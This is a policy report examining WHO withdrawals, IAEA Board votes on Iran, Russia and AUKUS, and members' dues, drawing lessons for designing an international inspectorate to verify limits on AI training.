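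The Board took no position. AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reports that Israel was the only one of the Board's 34 members to speak about the American exit. Israel's ambassador said there was "no valid reason" to discuss it further. China, which was not on the Board, expressed astonishment at the silence, and its representative told the meeting that "members cannot enter or exit at their will".

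In May 2026, the Assembly passed a routine resolution on members in arrears that would suspend the American vote from May 2027 unless the United States paid. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reported that a committee had approved this by consensus and without debate, in a list that also included nine developing countries. Iran had been on the list but paid enough to be removed.

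Only a member can have its vote suspended, so the resolution implies that the United States is still a member. Gian Luca Burci, a former legal counsel of the WHO, called the decision "consequential" for this reason. The decision changes little in practice, because the United States has stopped attending and would not be voting anyway.

### Argentina leaves without a reserved right

Argentina announced its withdrawal two weeks after Trump's order and gave the UN formal notice in March 2025. It had not reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, so it relied on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The state must then give twelve months' notice.

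The UN's legal counsel declined to judge whether Argentina qualified and referred the question to the Assembly. Tedros advised members not to accept the notice as effective. In February 2026, the Executive Board ignored this advice and adopted without objection a draft by Argentina and Israel recommending that the Assembly endorse the exit.

At the Assembly, Paraguay wanted to recognize Argentina's departure, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave Argentina's status open. They settled on a text that both sides could read as a victory. It "noted" the notification and added that no further action "at this stage is desirable". *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) described the result as a legal grey area. Argentina's foreign minister said the text confirmed that the exit was legally valid (*World Health Organization members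 note Argentina's withdrawal letter*, Buenos Aires Times, 2026). Sigrid Kranawetter, who directs the WHO's work with its governing bodies, objected even to the word "withdrawal", saying "you don't stop your membership".

This uncertainty had already come up in practice before the Assembly met. Early in 2026 a cruise ship that had left an Argentine port reported a cluster of hantavirus, an infection that people usually catch from rodents. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* points out that it was unclear which organization Argentina had to report the cases through. Kranawetter said that the WHO had worked closely with Argentina on the outbreak, so cooperation seems to have continued. But it depended on goodwill, because nobody could be sure which duties still applied.

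### Washington's reasons and the WHO's replies

The main American complaint is about COVID-19. In January 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) accused the WHO of declaring a global emergency too late, praising China despite signs that it was underreporting cases, and playing down the risks of airborne spread and of spread by people without symptoms. The WHO replied that no organization or government got everything right, but that it had acted quickly and shared what it knew.

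Some of these charges are fair. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, but the WHO declared an emergency only on 30 January. An independent panel set up at the Assembly's request later found that the WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. In March 2020 the WHO also told the public that the virus was not airborne, which was wrong.

Rubio and Kennedy went further and blamed "WHO-driven restrictions" for ruining small businesses. This charge is much weaker. The WHO recommended masks, vaccines and distancing, but it says it never recommended mandates or lockdowns, and it had no power to impose them.

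The second complaint is about China's influence. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites the WHO's "inability to demonstrate independence" from its members' political influence. HHS also objected that the WHO had dismissed a laboratory origin for the virus even though China had withheld data. In 2021 a joint team of Chinese and international experts called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but Tedros said at once that every hypothesis remained open. The WHO could neither make China hand over the data nor enter Wuhan uninvited. Taiwan's exclusion from the Assembly is better evidence of Beijing's influence, although the other members accepted it. In its general reply, the WHO said it had always dealt with the United States "in good faith, with full respect for its sovereignty", according to UN News' *US withdrawal from WHO ‘risks global safety’, agency says in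 detailed rebuttal* (2026).

Trump wrote in the order that China "contributes nearly 90 percent less" than the United States, which is wrong for dues. Healio's *Trump signs order withdrawing US from WHO, ‘endangering health everywhere’* (2025) puts the American share at 22% and the Chinese share at around 15%, so China owed about a third less. The 90% figure is roughly right only if it includes voluntary contributions, which the United States could have cut without leaving. According to HHS's *Fact Sheet*, the United States had recently been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, so more than four fifths of the expense was optional.

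### New health rules without the United States

The United States also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations while it still considered itself a WHO member. The Assembly had adopted them in 2024, partly to create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The United States objected in July 2025, just before the amendments would have become binding on it. Kennedy and Rubio argued that the amended rules would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, but the WHO's recommendations under the Regulations remain nonbinding. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect for most other members that September, and that the administration now says the Regulations as a whole do not bind the United States.

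The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. In May 2025, 124 states voted for it and eleven, including Russia, Israel, Italy and Iran, abstained. The United States and Argentina did not vote.

The negotiators had left the hardest issue, how to share pathogens and the benefits that come from them, to an annex. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines and drugs in return for sending samples and genetic data. The European Union and other governments with large drug industries want companies to transfer technology only voluntarily. No state can sign the agreement until the annex is finished. The negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026 and now have until May 2027. An AI agreement that left inspection rules to a later annex could stall in the same way, so that no government would be bound by it even though all had endorsed it.

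The annex also came up at the UN. On 25 September 2026 the United States objected to a nonbinding declaration on pandemic preparedness, so governments could not adopt it by consensus and had to send it to the full General Assembly for a vote. Erica Schwartz, head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, complained of "divisive ideologies" and of references to the unfinished negotiation. The World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) is openly hostile to the administration, but also reports that the European Union, Germany and Italy were unhappy with the text.

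The United States has used funding to pressure other health organizations without leaving them. In June 2025, Kennedy told donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi that the United States would give it nothing more until it regained public trust. In early 2026, the administration reportedly made new funding conditional on Gavi phasing out vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.

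The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) serves as the WHO's regional office for the Americas, but it is older than the WHO and has its own members and budget. The United States still belongs to PAHO and is supposed to pay half of its members' dues. *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reported that the United States owed PAHO nearly $135 million and that the president's 2027 budget request, which called PAHO and the WHO "corrupt organizations", would end US funding for PAHO. Congress could still fund PAHO, and more than 100 former officials from both parties have asked it to.

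### China's position since the American exit

China told the Assembly in May 2025 that it would give the WHO $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, about a seventh of what the United States had recently been giving by the American department's figures. It was unclear how much of the sum would be new money rather than dues China already owed. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reported that China's voluntary donations remained low in 2025. China has not replaced American money so far, though one year is too short to conclude that it will not keep its pledge.

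The Star also calls China the WHO's biggest assessed contributor. This is true only if the United States is excluded, and the WHO still billed the United States for 2026. However, China now pays more in dues than any other country.

Members will choose the next director-general in May 2027, at the same Assembly where the American suspension is due to begin. China knows how useful the office is, because its candidate Margaret Chan, a former health director of Hong Kong, held it from 2007 to 2017. As a member, the United States could have lobbied and voted against a candidate it considered too close to Beijing. Its absence makes the Chinese influence it complained about more likely, and that influence would give a future administration another reason to stay out.

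### Whether the exit will last

The WHO has lost great powers before and got them back. In 1949 the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Belarus gave notice that they were leaving, and other communist governments in Eastern Europe soon followed. Brock Chisholm, the WHO's first director-general, pointed out that its Constitution had no exit clause, and he classed them as "inactive". He said "the erring brothers" would find their seats waiting when they wished to return. The departing countries stopped paying, which left a large budget shortfall.

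Stalin died in 1953, and by 1956 the governments that had left were back. They paid 5% of the dues for the years they had missed and did not have to apply for membership again. In 2026 the Assembly took its wording on Argentina from its 1950 resolution on these countries.

The Soviet precedent is encouraging for the WHO, but the American case is legally different because the Soviet Union had no right to withdraw. If the United States ever paid its arrears, the WHO would find it hard to deny that the withdrawal was valid. Refusing to pay therefore leaves room to argue that the United States never left.

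Think Global Health suggests that this argument would spare a future president a two-thirds Senate vote, which would probably be impossible to win. This overstates the obstacle, because Congress authorized membership in 1948 by an ordinary joint resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Health Organization (WHO)* (2025) mentions new legislation as an alternative to Senate approval of a treaty. Even so, sending a delegate and negotiating a payment plan would be much easier than passing a law.

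Some Republicans want to close this route. In January 2025, Representative Andy Biggs introduced a bill that would repeal the 1948 authorization and bar spending on the WHO. *Congress Wants to Make America's WHO Exit Permanent* (Terrell, 2026), published in September 2026 in the conservative magazine *The New American*, urges Congress to act so that a later administration could not restore membership. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress. Even if one passed, a later Congress could repeal it.

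The American record with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, suggests that the exit from the WHO may well be temporary, but that a return might be too. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, came back in 2003, left again in 2018 and came back in 2023. In July 2025 it announced a third departure, which takes effect at the end of December 2026. American policy on the WHO has also changed with the presidency. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in 2020, retracted it in 2021 and gave notice again in 2025.

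### An AI body with a one-year exit

Requiring a year's notice of withdrawal would protect an AI agreement less than it seems to. The United States stopped funding the WHO and began recalling its staff as soon as Trump ordered the withdrawal. If it treated an AI inspectorate the same way, inspectors could immediately lose access to American data centers while the United States was still legally bound by the agreement. China would then probably not keep its own data centers open to inspectors. Negotiators should therefore plan for cooperation to end on the day notice is given. They could, for example, require dues in advance and store copies of monitoring data outside the country that produced them.

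Making payment a condition of exit would not keep an AI power in an oversight body either. A debt of $260 million did not stop the United States from leaving the WHO, and that is far less than the cost of the largest AI data centers.

The WHO's refusal to settle who is a member would do more harm in an AI agreement than it does in health. The WHO can leave a country's membership unresolved for years without much harm, because other countries still benefit from reporting outbreaks to one another. But each side accepts limits on AI training only if the other does. If the United States stopped admitting inspectors but remained a member on paper, China would need to know whether it still had to comply. An AI agreement should settle this in its text, perhaps by releasing the other parties once a member has refused inspectors access for a set number of days.

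Unclear membership status is less of a problem for sharing incident alerts or scientific findings. American scientists kept advising on flu vaccines after Trump's withdrawal order, and Argentina worked with the WHO on hantavirus.

Congress could make an American promise more durable by requiring its own consent for withdrawal. In 2023, it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on that law, and such a law would not stop a president from staying in an organization while refusing to cooperate with it.

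## How the IAEA Board votes, and what is meant by calling it politicized

Governments that lose an argument at the IAEA usually stay and complain that the agency has become political, although North Korea quit in 1994 in a dispute over inspections. Iran, Russia and China make this complaint about the Board of Governors, which reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. The United States said much the same about the General Conference in 1982, when its delegation walked out.

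### Who sits on the Board and what majority it needs

The Board has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, which serve for a year and can return every year. The General Conference elects the other 22, half of them each September, and they serve for two years and then have to sit out a term. Latin America has five of the elected seats, Africa and Western Europe have four each, Eastern Europe has three, the Middle East and South Asia has two, and the Far East and South East Asia and the Pacific have one each. The last two seats move between areas.

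Most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting, so a resolution passes if more members vote for it than against it, even if many abstain.

This rule helps the United States and its allies. In 2025–26, NATO members held 12 seats, and Australia and Japan brought the group to 14, well short of half. But 14 votes are enough to pass a resolution unless at least 14 other members vote against it, and most governments that dislike a resolution prefer to abstain. Russia's envoy complained in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the International Organizations* (Ulyanov, 2026) that the sponsors of a resolution on Iran relied on "the numerical majority of Western states". Western states do not hold a majority of seats, but the voting rule often lets them win as if they did.

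The complaint is almost as old as the agency. Mayhew records that in 1961 the Soviet Union objected to an "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies, and wanted to divide the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. Russia's position has since weakened. Soviet allies used to fill the elected seats for Eastern Europe, but in 2025–26 two NATO members, Lithuania and Romania, held two of the three.

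Each member has one vote in the General Conference, where the United States does less well than on the Board. A week after the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, the Conference elected Iran to the committee that organizes its sessions, a seat with little power, despite American opposition. The source is *Iran Wins IAEA Committee Seat Despite US Effort to Block It* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays Iranian state media.

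### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors who find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach, and it "shall report the non-compliance" to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off technical assistance, and the General Conference can suspend the state's rights as a member.

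In practice the secretariat describes what inspectors found and what the state has failed to explain, and the Board decides whether that amounts to non-compliance. The Board has not always been consistent. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. South Korea had come forward itself and then cooperated, which was a reason for leniency, but it was also an American ally.

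The Board can also report a state to the Security Council without proof that the state has diverted material. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, it can do so if the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. Article III.B.4 of the Statute separately requires the agency to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence.

### The votes on Iran

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Decision |
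|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 (Venezuela) | 12, including Russia and China | Found Iran in non-compliance but put off reporting it |
| 4 February 2006 | 27, including Russia and China | 3 (Cuba, Syria, Venezuela) | 5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 (Russia, China, Burkina Faso) | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance but put off reporting it |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 (Russia, China, Niger) | 12 | Demanded information on enriched uranium and bombed sites |
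| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 (Russia, China, Niger) | 10 | Demanded information and access again |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 (Russia, China, Niger) | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

Two members did not vote in June 2025, and one did not vote on each later occasion. In June 2026 that member was Venezuela, which was not allowed to take part, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*. Members that fall two years behind with their dues lose their vote.

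The first pair of votes followed the discovery that Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for 18 years. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and the Board made no finding while the talks seemed to be working. Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005, and the Board found it in non-compliance the following month. In January 2006 Iran resumed research on enrichment. The foreign ministers of the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany then agreed in London that the Board should report Iran to the Council, but that the Council should wait until March before acting. Russia and China voted in favor on those terms.

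In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and in December it began imposing sanctions. Russia and China voted for every round of sanctions through 2010. They were able to soften the terms, and neither wanted Iran to have a bomb.

India also voted against Iran both times. It was then negotiating a nuclear deal with the United States, and in January 2006 the American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, said publicly that Congress would probably let the deal die if India voted the other way. India therefore had a strong reason to vote with Washington, whatever it thought of the inspectors' evidence.

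### When the latest finding was made

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. In paragraph 3 of that day's resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. In the resolution of June 2026, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), it only "recalls" this finding and regrets that Iran has not corrected its non-compliance. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding a year late, to June 2026, and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to bombed sites.

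Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, one day after the Board's finding, so the finding cannot have been a response to Iran's refusal of access to the bombed sites.

The finding concerned past activity at sites that Iran had never declared, where inspectors had detected particles of processed uranium. In May 2025 the director general, Rafael Grossi, concluded that three of these sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of a secret nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it, and the agency did not know where. Iran replied that it had declared everything.

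### How the inspectors lost access

Before the Israeli campaign, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iran's declared plants, though Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in 2022. The United States joined the campaign on 22 June 2025, and the fighting stopped two days later. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in early July.

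Cooperation then partly recovered. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Grossi said the agreement set out clear procedures for inspections, while Araghchi said the nature of access was still to be discussed. At the end of September Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had suspended. Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement after the Board's November resolution (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Ulyanov noted, however, that by March 2026 inspectors had been able to work at every Iranian nuclear facility that the strikes had not damaged.

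A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Ulyanov counted four strikes on the perimeter of the Bushehr nuclear power station in March and early April. Inspectors visited Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. A memorandum signed in Islamabad later that month was supposed to calm the conflict, but fighting soon resumed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, in the week of the September vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan.

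By then the agency had had no access to any Iranian nuclear facility for a whole quarterly reporting period, according to the four Western sponsors of the September resolution. Iran had agreed to another visit to Bushehr in mid-September, but Bushehr is a power station, and the main worry is Iran's enriched uranium. Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has been unable to check.

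### The Security Council does nothing

The Security Council met on the Board's report on 27 October 2026. Grossi asked Iran to provide information and access "without any further delay", according to an AFP report reposted by nuclear-news as *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's representative, Amir Saeid Iravani, called the meeting an "established double standard" that shielded the aggressor. The Council took no action against Iran, since Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. It has not condemned the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites either, and the United States could veto any resolution that did.

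The Council is deadlocked on the one subject on which the inspectors need its help, but it can still agree on other matters concerning Iran. In March 2026 it passed a resolution calling on Iran to stop attacking its neighbors. Russian officials called the resolution biased, but Russia did not veto it.

### What Iran, Russia and China object to

The three governments set out their case on the day of the September vote in *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna. They called the 2025 finding "politically motivated and far-fetched" and said it had paved the way for the attacks. They complained that the new resolution did not mention the attacks, even though these were the main reason inspectors could not work. They also regard the restored UN sanctions as void, and said that asking Grossi to report on them risked politicizing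 "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter".

The complaint about the omission is fair. A technical account of why inspectors cannot enter a plant should mention that two air forces have bombed it, and one of the resolution's sponsors carried out some of that bombing.

The claim that the finding led to the attacks is weaker. Israel could not have prepared such a campaign overnight, so a vote the day before did not cause it. In June, Ulyanov claimed only that Israel used the resolution to justify the attack. That is more plausible and still damaging, because a government deciding whether to admit inspectors must consider how an enemy might use their findings.

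Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), also offered a legal defense in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He argued that the war had made safe access "materially impossible", and that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend obligations when it cannot perform them or when circumstances have fundamentally changed. International courts have rarely accepted either excuse. The argument is also awkward for Iran because Najafi said in the same speech that Iran had not suspended its obligations.

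Najafi's argument is stronger about wrecked buildings under threat of further bombing than about the complete written account of Iran's nuclear material that the Board also requested. Iran could supply that account without sending anyone into a tunnel. It may fear that the account would serve as a list of targets, which is an understandable reason to withhold it but does not make Iran unable to provide it.

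Najafi also argued that non-compliance requires proof, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. The Statute and Iran's agreement do not support that standard. Failing to declare nuclear material is a breach, and Article 19 of the agreement allows a report to the Council if the agency cannot rule out diversion. Iran's better argument is that the Board closed its file on Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015, but the uranium particles behind the 2025 finding were discovered from 2019 onward.

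### The American and European reply

The sponsors replied that the Board was only doing what the Statute required. In a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that "safeguards obligations are not optional", nor was the Board's duty to report. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, called the report a "procedural step" that the Statute required.

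The text of Article XII.C supports them, but the Board's record makes their argument harder to believe. By the sponsors' account, the Board put off its report in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026, to give Iran time to change course. If reporting was mandatory, the Board neglected its duty for almost 15 months, as it had for four months in 2005–06. In practice, Western governments and most other Board members have treated the report as a threat to hold over Iran. That is a political use of the report, though in this case it delayed action against Iran.

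The two sides also disagree about what resolutions achieve. Ulyanov said in June that they had never once led to positive results. Iran did respond to the June 2025 finding by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant, as DW reported. It responded to the November resolution by cancelling the Cairo agreement. In February 2006 it had responded to the Board's report by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol. But the sponsors can point to five postponements that did not change Iran's position either. The record gives little reason to think that a Board vote, or the lack of one, changes the mind of a government that has decided to resist.

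### The American walkout of 1982

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor under IAEA safeguards. The Board condemned the attack within a week, and the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously. At the General Conference in September 1982, Arab states and their supporters tried to suspend Israel's membership rights but fell short of the required two-thirds majority. They then challenged the Israeli delegation's credentials, which required only a simple majority, and won by 41 votes to 39.

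The American delegation walked out, and the United States stopped taking part in the agency's work and withheld funding. It returned in early 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel remained a full member.

The United States was right that the credentials vote was politicized, by any reasonable definition. A credentials committee is supposed to check that the right official signed a delegate's papers, and nobody seriously thought Israel's were forged. The US response also showed that a large contributor can reverse a vote by leaving, which Iran could not do.

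The contrast with 2025 supports Iran's case. The Board condemned Israel for bombing a safeguarded site in 1981 but did not condemn Israel or the United States for bombing several in June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International (2025) reported that Iran, Russia and China withdrew their own draft resolution under American pressure at the General Conference that September. Iran's safeguards record in 2025 was worse than Iraq's in 1981, but that does not explain why the Board should let the same kind of attack pass without comment.

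### Russia and the Zaporizhzhia plant

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022. The day before, the Board had condemned Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites, and it passed three more resolutions over the next two years.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | 26 | 2 (Russia, China) | 5 |
| 15 September 2022 | 26 | 2 (Russia, China) | 7 |
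| 17 November 2022 | 24 | 2 (Russia, China) | 7 |
| 7 March 2024 | 20 | 2 (Russia, China) | 12 |

The Board asked Russia to leave the plant, which Russia still occupies. Agency experts have been stationed there since September 2022, but only because Russia lets them in.

Support fell over these two years, although Russia still held the plant. This was partly because the Board's membership changed each September, and governments outside Europe may also have tired of the subject. The most surprising vote came in March 2026, when the United States sided with Russia and China against an IAEA resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine's energy system, Vesti.ru reported. American policy toward Russia had changed, while the attacks were of the same kind as before.

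### China's campaign against AUKUS

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Their reactors use weapons-grade uranium. The NPT allows this. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of ordinary inspection while the material powers a submarine, if the state first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. No state without nuclear weapons had ever used this exception.

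China objected that the plan would spread weapons material, and argued that all the agency's members should settle the terms by consensus instead of leaving them to Australia and the secretariat. China got the subject onto the Board's agenda in November 2021 and has kept raising it since. When Grossi reported in 2022 that he was satisfied with the three countries' cooperation, China called the report lopsided. China proposed a critical resolution at that year's General Conference but withdrew it for lack of support.

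China's concern has some technical merit. Inspectors cannot easily account for fuel sealed inside a submarine for decades, and other governments could use the same exception to hide a weapons program. But China has also opposed AUKUS because the submarines would patrol waters it wants to dominate, and its demand for consensus would have given it a veto. China could use the Board's agenda to embarrass the three governments but not to stop them.

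### Evidence and alignment in the Iran votes

The Board had the same members in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, so the tallies changed because governments changed their votes. Support rose from 19 to 21 to 23 while the inspectors' access shrank, and at least four members that had not supported the first resolution supported the last. American lobbying may have moved some of them, but the pattern is what one would expect if the reports were influencing undecided governments.

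Nine of the 23 votes for the September resolution came from outside the American alliance system as usually defined. Argentina, Chile and Peru sponsored the resolution, and six other countries voted for it without sponsoring it. The remaining votes came from the 12 NATO members on the Board, Australia and Japan, all of which were sponsors. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Two thirds is still a broad majority on a question that divides the great powers.

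Political alignment explains nearly everything on the other side. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 and against doing so in 2026. The evidence had not become weaker, since Iran had barely begun to enrich uranium in 2006 and had a stock close to weapons grade by 2025. The bombing does not explain the change either, because both countries voted against the finding of 12 June 2025, before the first attack. The main change was in their relations with the United States, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and years of US-China rivalry.

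Burkina Faso cast the third vote against in June 2025. Its Board term ended that September, and Niger then took a seat and voted against the next three resolutions. Both countries have military governments, belong to the same alliance and have moved closer to Russia.

The United States and its European allies are equally predictable. None of them has voted against a resolution on Iran because of an inspector's report. They also have not used the Board to criticize Israel for its reactor at Dimona, partly because Israel has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, which leaves fewer violations for the agency to find.

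The votes therefore reflected both the evidence and political alignment. The sponsors based their case on the secretariat's findings, which probably also swayed some uncommitted governments. The great powers and their close partners voted as their alliances would predict. It is hard to see 23 governments supporting the September resolution without the uranium particles and the missing stockpile, but no evidence seems likely to have won over Russia or China.

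### Whether the inspectors themselves are biased

Iran goes further than its two partners by accusing the secretariat as well as the Board. Najafi called the secretariat's reporting "unprofessional" and "politically influenced". Russia has been more careful. In June 2026 Ulyanov said that Grossi had "sought to provide an objective assessment", though Ulyanov had earlier faulted the agency for not condemning the attacks. Even the joint statement of September cites the director general's reports three times to support its own arguments, which suggests that the governments behind it do not consider the reports worthless.

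The agency's history gives some support to both views. In March 2003 Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq. This undercut the American case for war, and the United States later tried and failed to deny him a third term. A 2009 American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks described the next director general, Yukiya Amano, as "solidly in the U.S. court" on strategic decisions. But a director general's sympathies don't necessarily make the inspectors' findings false. Under Amano, the agency kept reporting that Iran was honoring the 2015 nuclear deal after President Trump had abandoned it.

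Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, and he continued to run the IAEA while he campaigned. Iranian officials accused him of shaping his reports to please Western governments. But Western support alone could not win him the post. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto one, so Grossi needed Russia and China as much as the United States.

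His incentive was to avoid offending any of the five. This could explain why he repeatedly warned against attacks on nuclear sites without condemning the governments that carried them out. On 27 October 2026 he presented the Iran case to the same Council that chooses the candidate. Even a scrupulous official would be open to suspicion in that position. An AI inspectorate could avoid the problem by barring its head from seeking another international post for some years.

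### What would do most harm to AI inspections

If the United States and China asked the IAEA to verify limits on AI training, the Security Council could not act against either country, because each could veto any action against itself. That would matter less than it does with Iran, because neither power would be relying on UN sanctions to restrain the other. If inspectors found that one had broken the limits, the other would respond by resuming its own training.

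Bloc voting on the Board would be a more serious obstacle to reaching an agreement at all. China has been on the losing side of every vote on Iran since June 2025 and of the votes on Zaporizhzhia from 2022 to 2024. It would expect American allies to vote for a finding against China and to abstain on one against the United States. The negotiators could avoid this problem by having inspectors send their results to both governments, rather than having the Board judge them. Each government would then draw its own conclusions, much as CTBTO members decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

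That arrangement would depend entirely on the inspectors, so a biased secretariat would do the most harm. Each government would use reports about the other's data centers to decide whether to keep restraining its own developers. If China believed that the inspectors favored Washington, or were passing what they saw to American intelligence, it would have no reason to accept their reports or let them in, whatever the voting rules were.

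There is much less evidence of bias in the IAEA's secretariat than of bloc voting on its Board, which is encouraging. But the secretariat is not fully separate from the Board, which appoints the director general and has authority over the staff under the Statute. China and the United States would therefore both want a say in choosing whoever ran the AI inspections.

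## Who pays the three organizations, and who is late

The United States and China owe the largest dues at all three organizations, counting the dues the WHO still bills the United States. They are also the two countries that AI inspectors would most need to visit. Either country could stop the inspections by paying late, even if it never refused an inspector entry.

### How members' dues work

When a country joins, it accepts a legal obligation to pay its assessed contributions, as the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* explains. The UN sets each member's share mainly by national income, with discounts for poor and indebted countries and a ceiling of 22% that only the United States reaches. China's share has grown with its economy, from about 1% in 2000 to 20% now. The two countries' combined share of the UN's regular budget is 42%, according to GZERO Media's *The UN’s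 “major donor syndrome”* (2026).

The three organizations adapt the UN's scale to their own memberships. At the IAEA, the two countries' combined share is higher, at 45%, partly because the agency's formula reduces what poorer members pay for safeguards.

| | IAEA | CTBTO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | €442.1 million in dues for 2026; €759 million with voluntary money | About $130 million a year | $4.2 billion for 2026–27, mostly voluntary |
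| US share of dues | About 25% | About 22% | 22%, unpaid |
| Chinese share of dues | About 20% | About 20% | About 20% |
| Known arrears | €124.2 million from all members, by the 2025 accounts | Some members behind in August 2026 | $260.6 million from the United States for 2024 and 2025 |
| A member can lose its vote when it owes | Two years' dues | One year's dues | Two years' dues |

The only penalty for late payment at the IAEA is losing the vote, which does little to get large payers to pay on time. The United States could owe almost half of the agency's annual regular budget before it lost its vote, and the United States and China together could owe almost 90% and both keep theirs. Venezuela lost its vote on the Board in June 2026, but its dues are so small that its debt hardly affects the agency.

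### Short of cash in Vienna

In June 2026 Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) responded that more than half the members had not paid, including some of those with the largest dues. According to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Grossi also warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments. The agency was still working in the autumn, so either some money arrived or the agency put off spending.

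The agency had a similar warning in September 2023, when members owed it more than €200 million and Grossi said it would run out of money within a month. *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*, from World Nuclear News, reported that 44% of members were in arrears, "including the major donors", and that Grossi thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way". Grossi knew of only one comparable episode, in 1995. By November 2025 the agency was short of cash again. In May 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented, although it judged the agency's overall finances stable.

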